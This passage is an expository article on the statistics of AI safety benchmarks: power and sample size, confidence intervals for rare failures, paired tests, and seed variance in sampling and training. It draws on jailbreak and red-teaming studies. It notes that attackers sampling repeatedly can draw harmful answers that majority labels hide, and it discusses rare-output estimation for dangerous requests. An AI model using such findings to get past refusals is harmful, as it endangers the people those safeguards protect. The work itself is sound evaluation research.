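The right unit of observation is not always obvious, though. Neuwinger and colleagues also tested whether harmful prompts that mention local groups and events succeed more often than plain translations, treating each of 58 languages as one observation. Apertus-8B failed 2.25 percentage points more often on the localized prompts, with an interval of 1.28 to 3.24. But all 58 languages use the same 200 requests, so a few requests that happen to work well in localized form could raise the rate in many languages at once. The interval is valid for new languages but probably too narrow for new requests. When the team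 resampled requests instead, the interval for the localized failure rate alone ran from 8.4% to 16.5%.

### How many questions a one-point gain needs

To reach p < 0.05, a measured difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly that large, about half of all measurements would fall short by chance. If the true difference were 2.80 standard errors, it would exceed the threshold by 0.84 standard errors, and 80% of measurements would reach significance. The minimum detectable difference at 80% power is therefore 2.8 times the standard error of the difference.

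Turned around, this gives Miller's sample-size formula:

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

- n is the number of independent questions needed.
- δ is the true difference that the test should be able to detect.
- α is the significance level, and z_α/2 is 1.96 when α is 0.05.
- β is the accepted chance of missing the difference, and z_β is 0.84 when β is 20%.
- ω² is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the two models' expected scores x.
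- σ_A² and σ_B² are the average variances due to luck in each model's answers.
- K_A and K_B are the numbers of times the evaluator asks each model each question.

Miller's example assumes that the questions vary widely in difficulty, that there is no randomness in the answers, and that the true difference is three points. Detecting that difference takes 969 questions, and Miller recommends that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000.

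For a safety score near 98%, the variance is lower but the differences of interest are smaller too. If each model gets its own questions, one answer per question, the middle term is just the sum of the two score variances:

n = 2.80² × (0.98 × 0.02 + 0.99 × 0.01) / 0.01² ≈ 2,300 questions per model

If both models answer the same questions, about 780 are enough when all of B's failures are also A's, and about 2,350 are needed when the models share no failures. Clustering raises the number needed. In a set of translations that clustered as strongly as MGSM, the 2,300 questions needed without clustering would become about 8,200, and a developer would do better to write new requests than to translate the old ones again.

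Most public safety benchmarks are much smaller than this, and the number of items can differ between papers that use the same benchmark. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) analyses a 400-item version of HarmBench from the public HELM Safety leaderboard. Neuwinger and colleagues used HarmBench's 200 direct requests, while Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) used 159 of those in *SafeStart*. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) gives a count of 602. MultiJail consists of 315 English prompts and their translations into nine languages, according to *BabelSafe* by Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026).

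The last column below gives the smallest improvement over a score of 98% that each set could detect with 80% power, if the questions were independent and each model had its own sample of questions.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Size as given by | Smallest detectable gain on 98% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest (harmless requests that a model should answer) | 250 | Kaur | None, not even a rise to 100% |
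| StrongREJECT (harmful requests) | 313 | Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues | None, not even a rise to 100% |
| MultiJail (harmful requests in ten languages) | 3,150 from 315 originals | Zhao and colleagues | 0.9 if all are independent; none if only the originals count |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 400 | *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* | 2.0, in effect a perfect score |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 520 | Kaur | 1.8 |
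| WildJailbreak (as run in one study) | 2,000 | *Safety for Whom?* | 1.1 |
| SafetyBench, Chinese subset (multiple-choice questions) | 2,100 | Kaur | 1.0 |

On StrongREJECT, a model that fails 2% of the time gives only about six unsafe answers. Even with the most favourable paired test, a new model with no failures would show a statistically significant improvement in only about 60% of comparisons. An unpaired test can't reliably detect a gain of half a percentage point on any of the listed sets.

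Scores in the middle of the range are noisier. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* counts a pass only when two judge models both give a perfect score, and the pass rate on HarmBench under this strict grading is 67%. At that level, an unpaired comparison on 400 questions can reliably detect only differences of about nine points or more.

Kaur reaches similar conclusions for a model that halves its failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. In simulations, HarmBench would detect the improvement 18.7% of the time, AdvBench 22.6%, and even the SafetyBench subset only 59.3%. These percentages match a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement, so the usual two-sided test would do worse. Kaur calculates that a two-sided test would need about 4,670 prompts per model for 80% power, but this treats the two models' results as independent samples. If the better model failed only on questions that the other also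 failed, about 1,560 shared prompts would be enough. Among the sets in the table with independent prompts, only the last two are larger than that.

A benchmark with low power can still detect large differences. *DualGauge* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 307 programming tasks and counted how often their code was both correct and secure. For Python, GPT-5's rate was 14.8%, with an interval of 10.6% to 19.3%, while the weakest model, Codestral-22B, had an interval of 1.6% to 6.1%. The intervals of the models in between overlapped, and Patir and colleagues call the ranking of those models approximate. Models with overlapping intervals may still differ, and since all ten attempted the same tasks, a paired test might have separated some of them.

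### What later work has added

Wang's *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separately measures the two parts of the error in Miller's formulas for many pairs of models. It finds that random variation in the models' answers usually contributes more error than the choice of questions. On a 500-question mathematics test, the error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the error from random variation in the answers. If safety tests behave the same way, evaluators can gain a lot of statistical power by asking each question several times. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduced the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

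Keller and colleagues replace the simple average with a statistical model that estimates how difficult each question is and how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. This requires more assumptions than Miller's formulas, but it shows evaluators which questions distinguish between models.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes that leaderboards report a resolution ratio, the number of questions in a benchmark divided by the number needed to detect a stated difference. If the ratio is below 1, readers know before seeing any scores that the test has less power than intended. For 98% against 99% without pairing, the ratio would be about 0.17 for HarmBench's 400 questions and 0.22 for AdvBench's 520. A test on either benchmark would miss the one-point gain more than 70% of the time.

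*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If so, the correct p-value for a difference reported as just significant, at p = 0.05, would be between 0.24 and 0.43.

### Paired tests in recent safety studies

Many open models are "mixtures of experts", which pass each piece of text through a few of their many subnetworks. Engineers use fewer subnetworks to make a model faster. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues used the exact paired test to check whether this also makes the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. They gave seven models the same 472 prompts before and after the change.

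Under a jailbreak that forbids the model to refuse, harmful answers rose from 46.6% to 65.0% on Qwen1.5-MoE, by 9.5 points on OLMoE, and by 6.6 points on DeepSeek-V2-Lite. All three increases were significant after a correction for the number of tests. Two other models became safer, and the last two showed no significant change. The team tested each prompt in three forms, plain and inside two jailbreaks, but analysed the forms separately. Pooling them would have tripled the apparent sample without adding any new requests.

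These effects are several times larger than the gains that system cards usually report. When the team reran the unmodified models with the prompts in a different order, the rate of harmful answers changed by as much as 2.75 points, so a one-point improvement would be hard to detect on this test.

Paired analysis supported only some of the gains that Zhao and colleagues claimed for BabelGuard-7B, their classifier for detecting unsafe text in many languages. They compared it with the best existing competitor on eight test sets, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a classifier misses unsafe text or raises false alarms. BabelGuard-7B scored higher on six sets. In a paired bootstrap with 10,000 resamples, four of these gains, between 0.06 and 0.13, had 95% intervals entirely above zero. The other two gains, both 0.02, had intervals that reached zero.

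Even the four confirmed gains need some caution. Zhao and colleagues report a gain of 0.13 on one set with an interval of 0.08 to 0.13, but a bootstrap interval would normally extend to both sides of the estimate. They also resampled individual prompts, not families of prompts. This matters for MultiJail, which repeats the same 315 prompts in ten languages. The gain there was 0.07, with an interval of 0.04 to 0.11. If the differences between the classifiers clustered as strongly as the scores on MGSM, which also has ten languages per question, the interval would run from roughly zero to 0.14.

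A paired test also needs a comparison in which either side could score higher. Patir and colleagues used a sign test, which works like McNemar's, to compare how often code was correct with how often it was both correct and secure. The gap was significant for all ten models in all three programming languages. But all code that is both correct and secure also counts as correct, so every difference had to favor the first measure. The low p-values show only that some correct programs were insecure, which a simple count would also show.

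## Scores close to 100% and rare failures

The error formulas used so far assume that measured scores follow a bell curve around the true score. This approximation works when a test produces plenty of both safe and unsafe answers. Many safety tests produce almost no unsafe answers, and then it fails even with hundreds of questions.

Suppose model A fails 4 of 200 questions and model B fails 2, so A scores 98% and B scores 99%. The textbook formula gives B a standard error of 0.70 points and a 95% interval of 97.6% to 100.4%, although no model can score above 100%. On any test with at least 14 questions, the interval extends above 100% whenever the model fails one, two or three questions.

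With no failures in 200 questions, the standard error is √(1 × 0 / 200) = 0. The interval then runs from 100% to 100%, even though 200 safe answers can't establish that the model never fails. Bootstrapping gives the same interval, because every resample contains only safe answers.

A model with a true failure rate of 1% will get a perfect score on 200 questions in 13% of tests. Mainly for this reason, the textbook 95% interval contains the true rate only about 86.5% of the time. With 1,000 questions, this rises to about 93%.

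### How often the textbook interval fails

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, measured the problem for language model tests in general. They drew 100 true scores at random between 0% and 100%. For each score, they simulated 200 tests of each of four lengths (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 tests in total. They counted how often each kind of interval contained the true score.

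With 100 questions, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. An exact calculation from the same assumptions gives about 87% for 30 questions, 77% for 10 and 50% for 3. With three questions, half of all tests end in all passes or all failures, which produces an interval of zero width that never contains the true rate.

The paper's full title warns against using the normal approximation with "fewer than a few hundred datapoints". For safety tests, the number of failures is a better guide than the number of questions to whether the approximation is reliable. For a model with a 1% failure rate, coverage with 1,000 questions is about the same as the simulated models' average coverage with 100.

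Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single score and Bayesian intervals for comparing two models. Bootstrap intervals also contained the true score too rarely. In small tests with clustered questions, even the clustered standard error was too small, and only intervals from a Bayesian model of the clusters contained the true score as often as they should.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* is the closest thing to a published reply, and reports its own simulations for tests with 15 to 100 questions. It also recommends the Wilson interval for a single pass/fail score, and strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 questions. It differs on paired comparisons, where an older method by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage and fewer false alarms than the Bayesian method of Bowyer's team.

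*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) considers all the usual replacements reasonable but prefers the Agresti-Coull interval, which adds roughly two successes and two failures to the data before applying the textbook formula. The Wilson interval's lowest coverage in the paper's simulations was 89%, with 11 observations and a true rate of 95%. The disagreement is therefore about which replacement to use, which makes little difference for most safety scores.

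### Three better intervals

The Wilson interval calculates the standard error from each candidate for the true failure rate, instead of from the measured rate. It keeps every candidate that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the measurement. With f as the measured failure rate, n as the number of questions and z = 1.96, the limits are

(f + z²/2n ± z × √(f(1 − f)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

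For model B, with 2 failures in 200:

```
centre      (0.01 + 3.84/400) / (1 + 3.84/200)                  =  1.92%
half-width  1.96 × √(0.01 × 0.99/200 + 3.84/160,000) / 1.0192   =  1.65%
interval                                                        =  0.27% to 3.57%
```

The exact, or Clopper-Pearson, interval uses the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of failures, instead of the bell curve. Its upper limit is the failure rate at which two or fewer failures would occur 2.5% of the time, and its lower limit is the rate at which two or more would occur 2.5% of the time. For B, the interval is 0.12% to 3.57%. The method guarantees at least 95% coverage for independent questions, but its intervals are usually wider than necessary.

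A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which is how plausible each failure rate was before the test. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, meaning that every rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible. After k failures in n questions, the updated distribution is Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1), and the interval is its middle 95%. For B it runs from 0.31% to 3.55%. Given the prior, the true rate is in this range with 95% probability. Many people misread an ordinary confidence interval this way.

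A uniform prior is an odd assumption for a modern model, since it treats a 50% failure rate as just as plausible as a 1% one. When Bowyer's team simulated models whose true scores followed a different distribution from the prior, the Bayesian intervals were too wide, but the problem shrank fairly quickly as the number of questions grew.

| Failures in 200 | Textbook interval for the failure rate (%) | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
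|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 1.88 | 0 to 1.83 | 0.01 to 1.82 |
| 2 | −0.38 to 2.38 | 0.27 to 3.57 | 0.12 to 3.57 | 0.31 to 3.55 |
| 4 | 0.06 to 3.94 | 0.78 to 5.03 | 0.55 to 5.04 | 0.81 to 5.02 |

### Four failures against two

Fisher's exact test compares two failure counts without relying on the bell curve. A and B have six failures between them, split four to two. If the models are equally safe and each had its own 200 questions, each failure is equally likely to come from either model, much like the coin tosses in McNemar's test. Six tosses split evenly in 20 of 64 cases, and the other 44 are at least as lopsided as four to two, so the p-value is about 44/64, or 0.69. Fisher's test corrects slightly for the fixed number of answers per model and gives 0.685, compared with 0.41 from the textbook calculation.

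The less cautious "mid-p" variant, which counts only half the probability of the observed split, gives 0.45. If both models answered the same questions and A also failed the two that B failed, the exact paired test would give 0.5. A Bayesian analysis with uniform priors gives a probability of about 78% that B is safer. By any of these methods, the test provides very little evidence about which model is safer.

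Even a perfect score for B might not be significantly better than A's. With 200 questions each and no failures for B, A would have to fail at least six for the difference to be significant (p = 0.03). Five failures, a score of 97.5%, would give p = 0.06.

The choice of method can decide whether a result counts as significant. *PresenceBench* (2026), which examines how models adapt to a user's state, found 6 safety failures in 72 cases with an added "orchestration" policy and 1 in 72 without it. The textbook formula gives a p-value of 0.0496, just under the usual 0.05 threshold, but Fisher's test gives 0.116. A confidence interval for the difference, built from the two Wilson intervals, runs from 0.6 percentage points fewer failures with the policy to 15.7 points more. The paper reports the difference only as a hypothesis for further work, which seems right.

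### Half as many failures, or one point better

"Half as many failures" and "one point better" both describe the results of A and B. The first is a relative figure that compares B's failures with A's, and the second is the absolute difference as a percentage of all 200 questions.

B had half as many failures as A, but the difference is only two answers. If each of the six failures is treated as a coin toss between A and B, an exact 95% interval for B's true failure rate runs from about one-twentieth of A's to three and a half times A's.

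"One point better" has the opposite fault, because it can make a valuable improvement sound trivial. If a product received a million requests of this kind, a true rise from 98% to 99% would halve the number of unsafe answers, preventing 10,000. A fall in the failure rate from 0.02% to 0.01% would also halve the number, but it would prevent only 100.

A larger test does not necessarily help with the relative claim. Suppose A failed four times and B twice in 100,000 questions each. The gap would be 0.002 points, give or take 0.005, so the developer could say with confidence that the scores were almost identical. But the p-value would still be 0.69 and the ratio would be as uncertain as before, because that uncertainty depends on the number of failures, which is still six. A developer who reports the counts (4 of 200 and 2 of 200) lets readers work out the gap, the ratio and the uncertainty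 in each.

The number of incidents predicted from a failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates each model's failure rate from 9,000 answers to 90 prompts, then multiplies it by the expected number of queries. GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.10% of its answers, while Gemma produced essentially none but failed to refuse in 14.14%. Counting gibberish as unsafe therefore raises GPT-OSS's expected incidents relative to Gemma's.

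### What no failures in n trials means

If a model fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, which gives the rule of three: after n trials with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. For 200 questions the limit is 1.5%. (The two-sided intervals in the table give about 1.8% because they allow only a 2.5% error at that end.)

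Kaur applies the rule to public benchmarks. A perfect result on AdvBench's 520 prompts is consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.57%, or one in 174. This is useful evidence against common failures, since a model that fails 1% of the time would pass all 520 prompts only 0.5% of the time, but a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would pass them all 59% of the time.

The rule needs a count of independent trials, which developers often leave out. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a 0% failure rate reported without a denominator or a rounding rule may not mean zero failures. For example, four failures in 1,000 would round to 0%.

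Several answers to the same prompt also form a cluster, so they are not independent trials. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), models answered each prompt three times. There were no failures in 81.7% of prompt-model pairs, but several prompts failed all three times.

A failure rate can depend on whether failures are counted per prompt or per answer. In its model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported that the model gave an answer judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. Kaur calculates an exact interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts. But the model had answered each prompt five times, and Anthropic did not report how many of those 1,640 answers were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the failure rate per answer, which is closer to what users experience.

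### Failures that occur once in 100,000 uses

A model that fails once in 100,000 uses would produce about ten failures in a million uses. Such a model would pass AdvBench without a failure 99.5% of the time. Even a developer who tested 100,000 independent prompts would see no failure 37% of the time. To bring the 95% upper limit on the failure rate down to one in 100,000, the developer would need about 300,000 prompts without a failure. Showing that a new model had halved the rate would take about 4.7 million prompts per model for 80% power.

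A single reproducible failure proves that the model can fail, and testers can look for one deliberately instead of sampling prompts at random. Kaur gives the hypothetical example of a red-teaming campaign (an organized attempt to make the model misbehave) that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign didn't make a model misbehave, that would be as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 random prompts without a failure, in a test to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. To learn a campaign's real success rates, developers would have to try it on models already known to be unsafe, and Kaur notes that almost none report such a figure. A campaign's success rate also doesn't measure how often ordinary users will encounter the failure.

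These limits apply only to requests like those in the test, so the failure rate on real users' requests could be far higher. Simulating production use before a release, as OpenAI has done, can make the test requests more like real ones.

### Extrapolating to rare failures

Some researchers try to estimate the probability of rare failures without waiting for them to happen. A prompt may have a small chance of producing a harmful answer even if the model has refused every time someone tried it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. In most of their experiments, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence from the model's output probabilities, without needing the model to produce it.

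The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and takes the ten highest scores in the test. In theory, for many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly linearly at the highest scores. The method fits a line to this trend and extends it to estimate how dangerous the worst prompt in a much larger set would be.

The forecasts were tested on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 prompts were used to predict the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all test sizes. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

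Forecasts of the chance that at least one answer would be harmful were off by a factor of about 20 on average, even with 1,000 test prompts. Such forecasts can separate a negligible risk from a serious one, but they are far too rough to show that one model fails half as often as another. Jones and colleagues checked the forecasts only for deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the test, with prompts from the same source. They did not test what happens when attackers adapt or users change their habits.

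Other methods estimate how often even rarer events happen, but researchers have validated them mostly on tiny models. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often small language models would produce a particular token (a word or part of one) on random inputs. One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that trigger the rare output and then corrects for over-representing them. Another fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values and extends it to the rare cases. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both beat ordinary random sampling.

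*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used the same task for probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and compared the estimates with a reference from about 4.3 billion random samples. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often returned an estimate of exactly zero, the same error as with the textbook formula. The best earlier method based on internal values tended to overestimate. The paper's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps and multiplies their probabilities. For example, five steps with a one-in-ten chance each give a probability of one in 100,000. This method had less bias than the earlier one, but its errors varied more from token to token.

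The models in these experiments had one to four layers, and the inputs were random tokens rather than user requests. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not a safety certificate. They also cite a method by Angell and colleagues (2026) that is closer to practical use. It alters a model's internal values to make harmful answers to a given prompt more common, then corrects for the change to estimate how often the unaltered model would produce them. This needs far fewer samples than asking the same question repeatedly. However, it gives the failure rate for only one prompt, so a developer would still need to know which prompts people will send.

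## Random seeds in answering and in training

Two teams could train a model on the same data with the same method, test it on the same questions and still get different safety scores. One reason is that a model generates its answers partly at random, and a number called the sampling seed determines which of the possible answers appears. Training is also partly random, and each run depends on its training seed. An evaluator can average out the randomness in the answers by asking each question several times, but doing the same for training requires training more models, which costs far more.

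### Why one model gives different answers

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a score, and software converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i and T is a setting called the temperature. At T = 1 the software draws the next token from the model's probabilities, and lower temperatures favour the more probable tokens. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of starting a refusal and a 40% chance of starting a harmful answer. At T = 0.5 the split becomes 69% to 31%. At a temperature of zero the software always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding), so the model would refuse every time.

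Even greedy decoding often gives different answers to the same prompt. Computers round the numbers they add, so a long sum can depend slightly on the order of the additions, and graphics processors may change that order depending on how many requests they are handling. If two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different token. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) compared five greedy answers to each of 876 harmful prompts. All five were identical for 73.4% of the prompts with Llama 3.1 8B, but for only 17.6% with Qwen 2.5 7B.

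*Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post for the machine learning conference ICLR, adds randomness in the environment to the list of causes. This matters for tests of AI agents, whose tasks may involve software that behaves differently between runs.

### How often safety labels change

Larsen's study, first posted in December 2025 and revised in October 2026, covers four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Each model answered 876 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench at four temperatures with five sampling seeds each, for 20 configurations per model and 70,080 answers in all. A judge model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table gives the percentage of prompts whose label changed at least once.

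| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | All 20 configurations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9 | 9.9 | 11.3 | 12.6 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 23.6 | 27.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2 | 15.4 | 20.1 | 22.8 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 27.7 |

The range of 18% to 28% in the last column includes prompts where only one of the 20 answers differed from the others, so it is less alarming than it sounds. If a model complied with a prompt 2% of the time, a test with 20 answers would show a change on that prompt about a third of the time.

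The number also depends on how a benchmark treats partial compliance. With three labels, the average across the four models is 24.9%. It drops to 17.8% if partial compliance counts as unsafe, and to 11.4% if it counts as safe. Some of the remaining changes come from the judge model, which occasionally gave different labels to identical answers.

A prompt was unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers had the same label. Of the 112 requests that Larsen classed as copyright-related, 89% were unstable, compared with none of the 15 prompts about self-harm. Larsen suggests that models answer less consistently when it is unclear what counts as harmful.

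For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also checked how often a single answer had the same label as the majority of five answers. The two agreed 98.7% of the time with greedy decoding and 90.3% at temperature 1, where using three answers raised agreement to 94.8%. These figures slightly overstate the reliability of a single answer, because it is one of the five used to determine the majority.

A majority label is also an odd measure for a safety test. If a model gives an unsafe answer in two tries out of five, the majority label is "safe", but two users in five get an unsafe answer. Across Larsen's four models, 13% of prompt-model pairs produced at least one fully compliant answer in 20 tries, and an attacker who can ask repeatedly needs only one. A failure rate should measure the average over all answers, which includes the unsafe answers that a majority label leaves out.

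### Why the average moves less than the labels

When an evaluator runs the same test twice on one model, the grades that change mostly cancel out in the average. Each change is equally likely to go from safe to unsafe or the reverse, like the coin tosses in McNemar's test, so if D grades change, the number of failures typically changes by only √D. If 100 of 876 grades change, the number of failures typically changes by 10, and the score by 1.1 percentage points.

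That is close to what Larsen's data suggest for Llama at temperature 1. The stability figures imply that two single runs would give different labels on roughly 100 to 130 of the 876 prompts. A benchmark with only two grades would record fewer changes, because some of these are between refusal and partial compliance. The score therefore changes little relative to the number of changed labels, but it can still move by as much as the gains that developers report.

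The standard error of 0.44 points for a score of 98% on 1,000 questions already includes the variation from the sampling seed, so adding a separate allowance for the seed would count that variation twice.

### Several answers per question

With K answers to each question, the chance in the answers contributes only 1/K as much variance as before. Miller works out the total gain for a test in which the probability of a correct answer varies evenly from 0% to 100% across questions:

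variance with K answers = variance with one answer × (1 + 2/K) / 3

Two answers per question remove a third of the variance, four remove half, and six remove five-ninths. Adding more answers can never remove more than two-thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions. The standard error falls more slowly than the variance, so six answers per question reduce it by only a third.

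The "2" and the "3" in the formula come from Miller's assumption about difficulty. More generally, if a share w of the variance comes from chance in the answers, K answers per question multiply the variance by 1 − w + w/K. In safety tests w could be anything from 0 to 1. Take model A from the running example, which scored 98% on 1,000 questions. If it has a 2% chance of failing each question, five answers per question reduce the standard error from 0.44 percentage points to 0.20. If it always fails the same 20 questions, repeated answers leave the standard error at 0.44.

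When the answer is a single token, as in many multiple-choice tests, an evaluator can use the probability the model gives to the correct answer instead of sampling an answer. This eliminates the randomness from sampling. The method doesn't work for tests that require a full written reply, including most tests of refusal.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make answers less random, unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature. For example, if a model's probability of answering correctly at temperature 1 varies evenly from one-third to 100% across the questions on a true-or-false test, its expected score is 67%. Greedy decoding raises the score to 75%, because the model then gets every question above 50% right and every question below 50% wrong. In a safety test, greedy decoding could similarly make a prompt look perfectly safe when it draws a harmful answer 40%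 of the time at the temperature users get.

### Fine-tuning with different seeds

Developers train language models in stages. During pretraining, a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Post-training then turns this base model into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Companies and researchers often fine-tune the finished model, training it further for a particular use.

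In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) examined how much the seed matters in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two sets of harmless instructions, with five seeds for each combination. They saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data, which gave 150 checkpoints with some further variants. They then counted how many of 440 unsafe requests from the safety benchmark SORRY-Bench each checkpoint fulfilled.

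In the most extreme case, Llama's failure rate after four passes was 73% with one seed and 82% with another. This was the widest of many ranges, so a typical difference between seeds would be smaller. Part of the 9-point gap also came from chance in the answers, because the team tested at a temperature of 0.7 as well as at zero. When they ran the benchmark five times on a single checkpoint, the results varied enough that a lucky or unlucky run might have changed a researcher's interpretation.

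Fine-tuning on either data set raised the failure rate of both models substantially, and this effect was large enough to see despite the noise. The effect of temperature was smaller and less certain. A higher temperature increased the average failure rate of the Llama models, but the ranges for the two temperatures overlapped so much that a researcher with only one seed might have found the opposite. Temperature had no visible effect on the Mistral models. In Larsen's study, full compliance was least common at temperature 1, possibly because the answers were less coherent.

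Fraser and colleagues therefore want anyone who reports that one model or method is safer than another to include some estimate of uncertainty. They ask reviewers to remember that five runs of one model may be more informative than single runs of five models. Repeating a fine-tuning run can be cheap. The team paid OpenAI $17.42 to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini once on one of the data sets.

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) discusses these results in a study of methods meant to preserve safety during fine-tuning. It names two highly cited methods, SaLoRA and SafeLoRA, and notes that the field still lacks a systematic comparison of them across models and settings.

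### 150 models from 25 data recipes

Fine-tuning seeds affect only the final stage of training. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) studies the effect of repeating pretraining as well.

Chang and colleagues started from DataDecide, a public collection of language models of several sizes, and used its one-billion-parameter models for the main experiment. These models cover 25 data recipes, each a body of text with its own sources and filters, with three models per recipe that differ only in their pretraining seed. They gave each of these 75 base models the same safety training twice, using two post-training seeds that changed only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. Each one answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times at temperature 1, for more than nine million answers in total. A judge model decided whether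 each answer was a refusal, and any answer that wasn't counts as a failure here.

The team then split the variance in the models' failure rates into three parts.

| Source of variation | Share of the variance (%) | 95% interval for the share (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49 | 12 to 70 | 3.5 |
| Pretraining run | 32 | 16 to 59 | 2.7 |
| Post-training seed | 19 | 11 to 37 | 2.1 |

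About half of the variance came from chance in training rather than from the data. The intervals are wide because there were only 25 recipes. Chance in the answers added a standard deviation of only 0.15 points, since each model gave about 64,000 answers. The shares of variance, unlike the standard deviations, include a correction for the judge model's errors.

The standard deviations show how well a few models can represent their recipe. With n_B pretraining runs per recipe and n_P post-training seeds per run, the standard error of the recipe's average failure rate is

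SE = √(σ_B² / n_B + σ_P² / (n_B × n_P))

where σ_B is the standard deviation for pretraining runs and σ_P the one for post-training seeds. Chang and colleagues give these values in percentage points:

| Pretraining runs | One post-training seed each | Two each | Four each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.44 | 3.11 | 2.93 |
| 2 | 2.43 | 2.20 | 2.07 |
| 3 | 1.99 | 1.79 | 1.69 |

A single model's score is thus an estimate of its recipe's average score, with a standard error of 3.44 points. Repeating only the post-training reduces this error little, because all the resulting models share the random effects of the same pretraining run. By the same formula, a standard error of one point requires 12 pretraining runs with one post-training seed each.

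Comparing single models often puts two recipes in the wrong order. For every pair of recipes, the team compared one model from each and checked the result against the averages of all six models per recipe. The order was reversed in 23.4% of cases. The rate was 45%, close to chance, for recipes less than one point apart and below 1% for recipes at least eight points apart. The six-model averages also have errors, so they are a good but imperfect reference.

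The models also differed in which prompts made them fail. For two models from the same pretraining run, per-prompt failure rates had a correlation of 0.984, after a correction for randomness in the answers. The correlation was 0.811 with a different pretraining seed and 0.779 with a different recipe. A developer who repeats only the post-training can therefore expect more benefit from a paired comparison than one who starts again from pretraining.

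The 20 answers per prompt also give an estimate of w, the share of the variance that comes from randomness in the answers. For 12 models from one recipe, the published figures imply that w was about 54%. Asking each question 20 times would then roughly halve the variance of a score. This fits Wang's 2025 result that randomness in the answers usually contributes more error than the choice of questions.

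Training again with the same seed doesn't reproduce the same model. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the models twice more from its original seed, on their own hardware. After post-training, the models from these three runs had an average correlation of 0.844 with one another, only slightly higher than the 0.814 for models trained with the same recipe but different seeds. In a separate check, runs with the same seed already differed after the first training step.

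### How large a gap two recipes need

The standard error of a difference between two recipes is √2 times the standard error for one. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the smallest measured gap that reaches the 0.05 level:

```
one model per recipe            1.96 × √2 × 3.44  =  9.5 points
three pretraining runs each     1.96 × √2 × 1.99  =  5.5 points
twelve pretraining runs each    1.96 × √2 × 0.99  =  2.8 points
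```

The recipes' true averages have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so if they follow a bell curve, only about one pair in 20 would differ by 9.5 points or more. A comparison of single models would miss nearly all the real differences between recipes.

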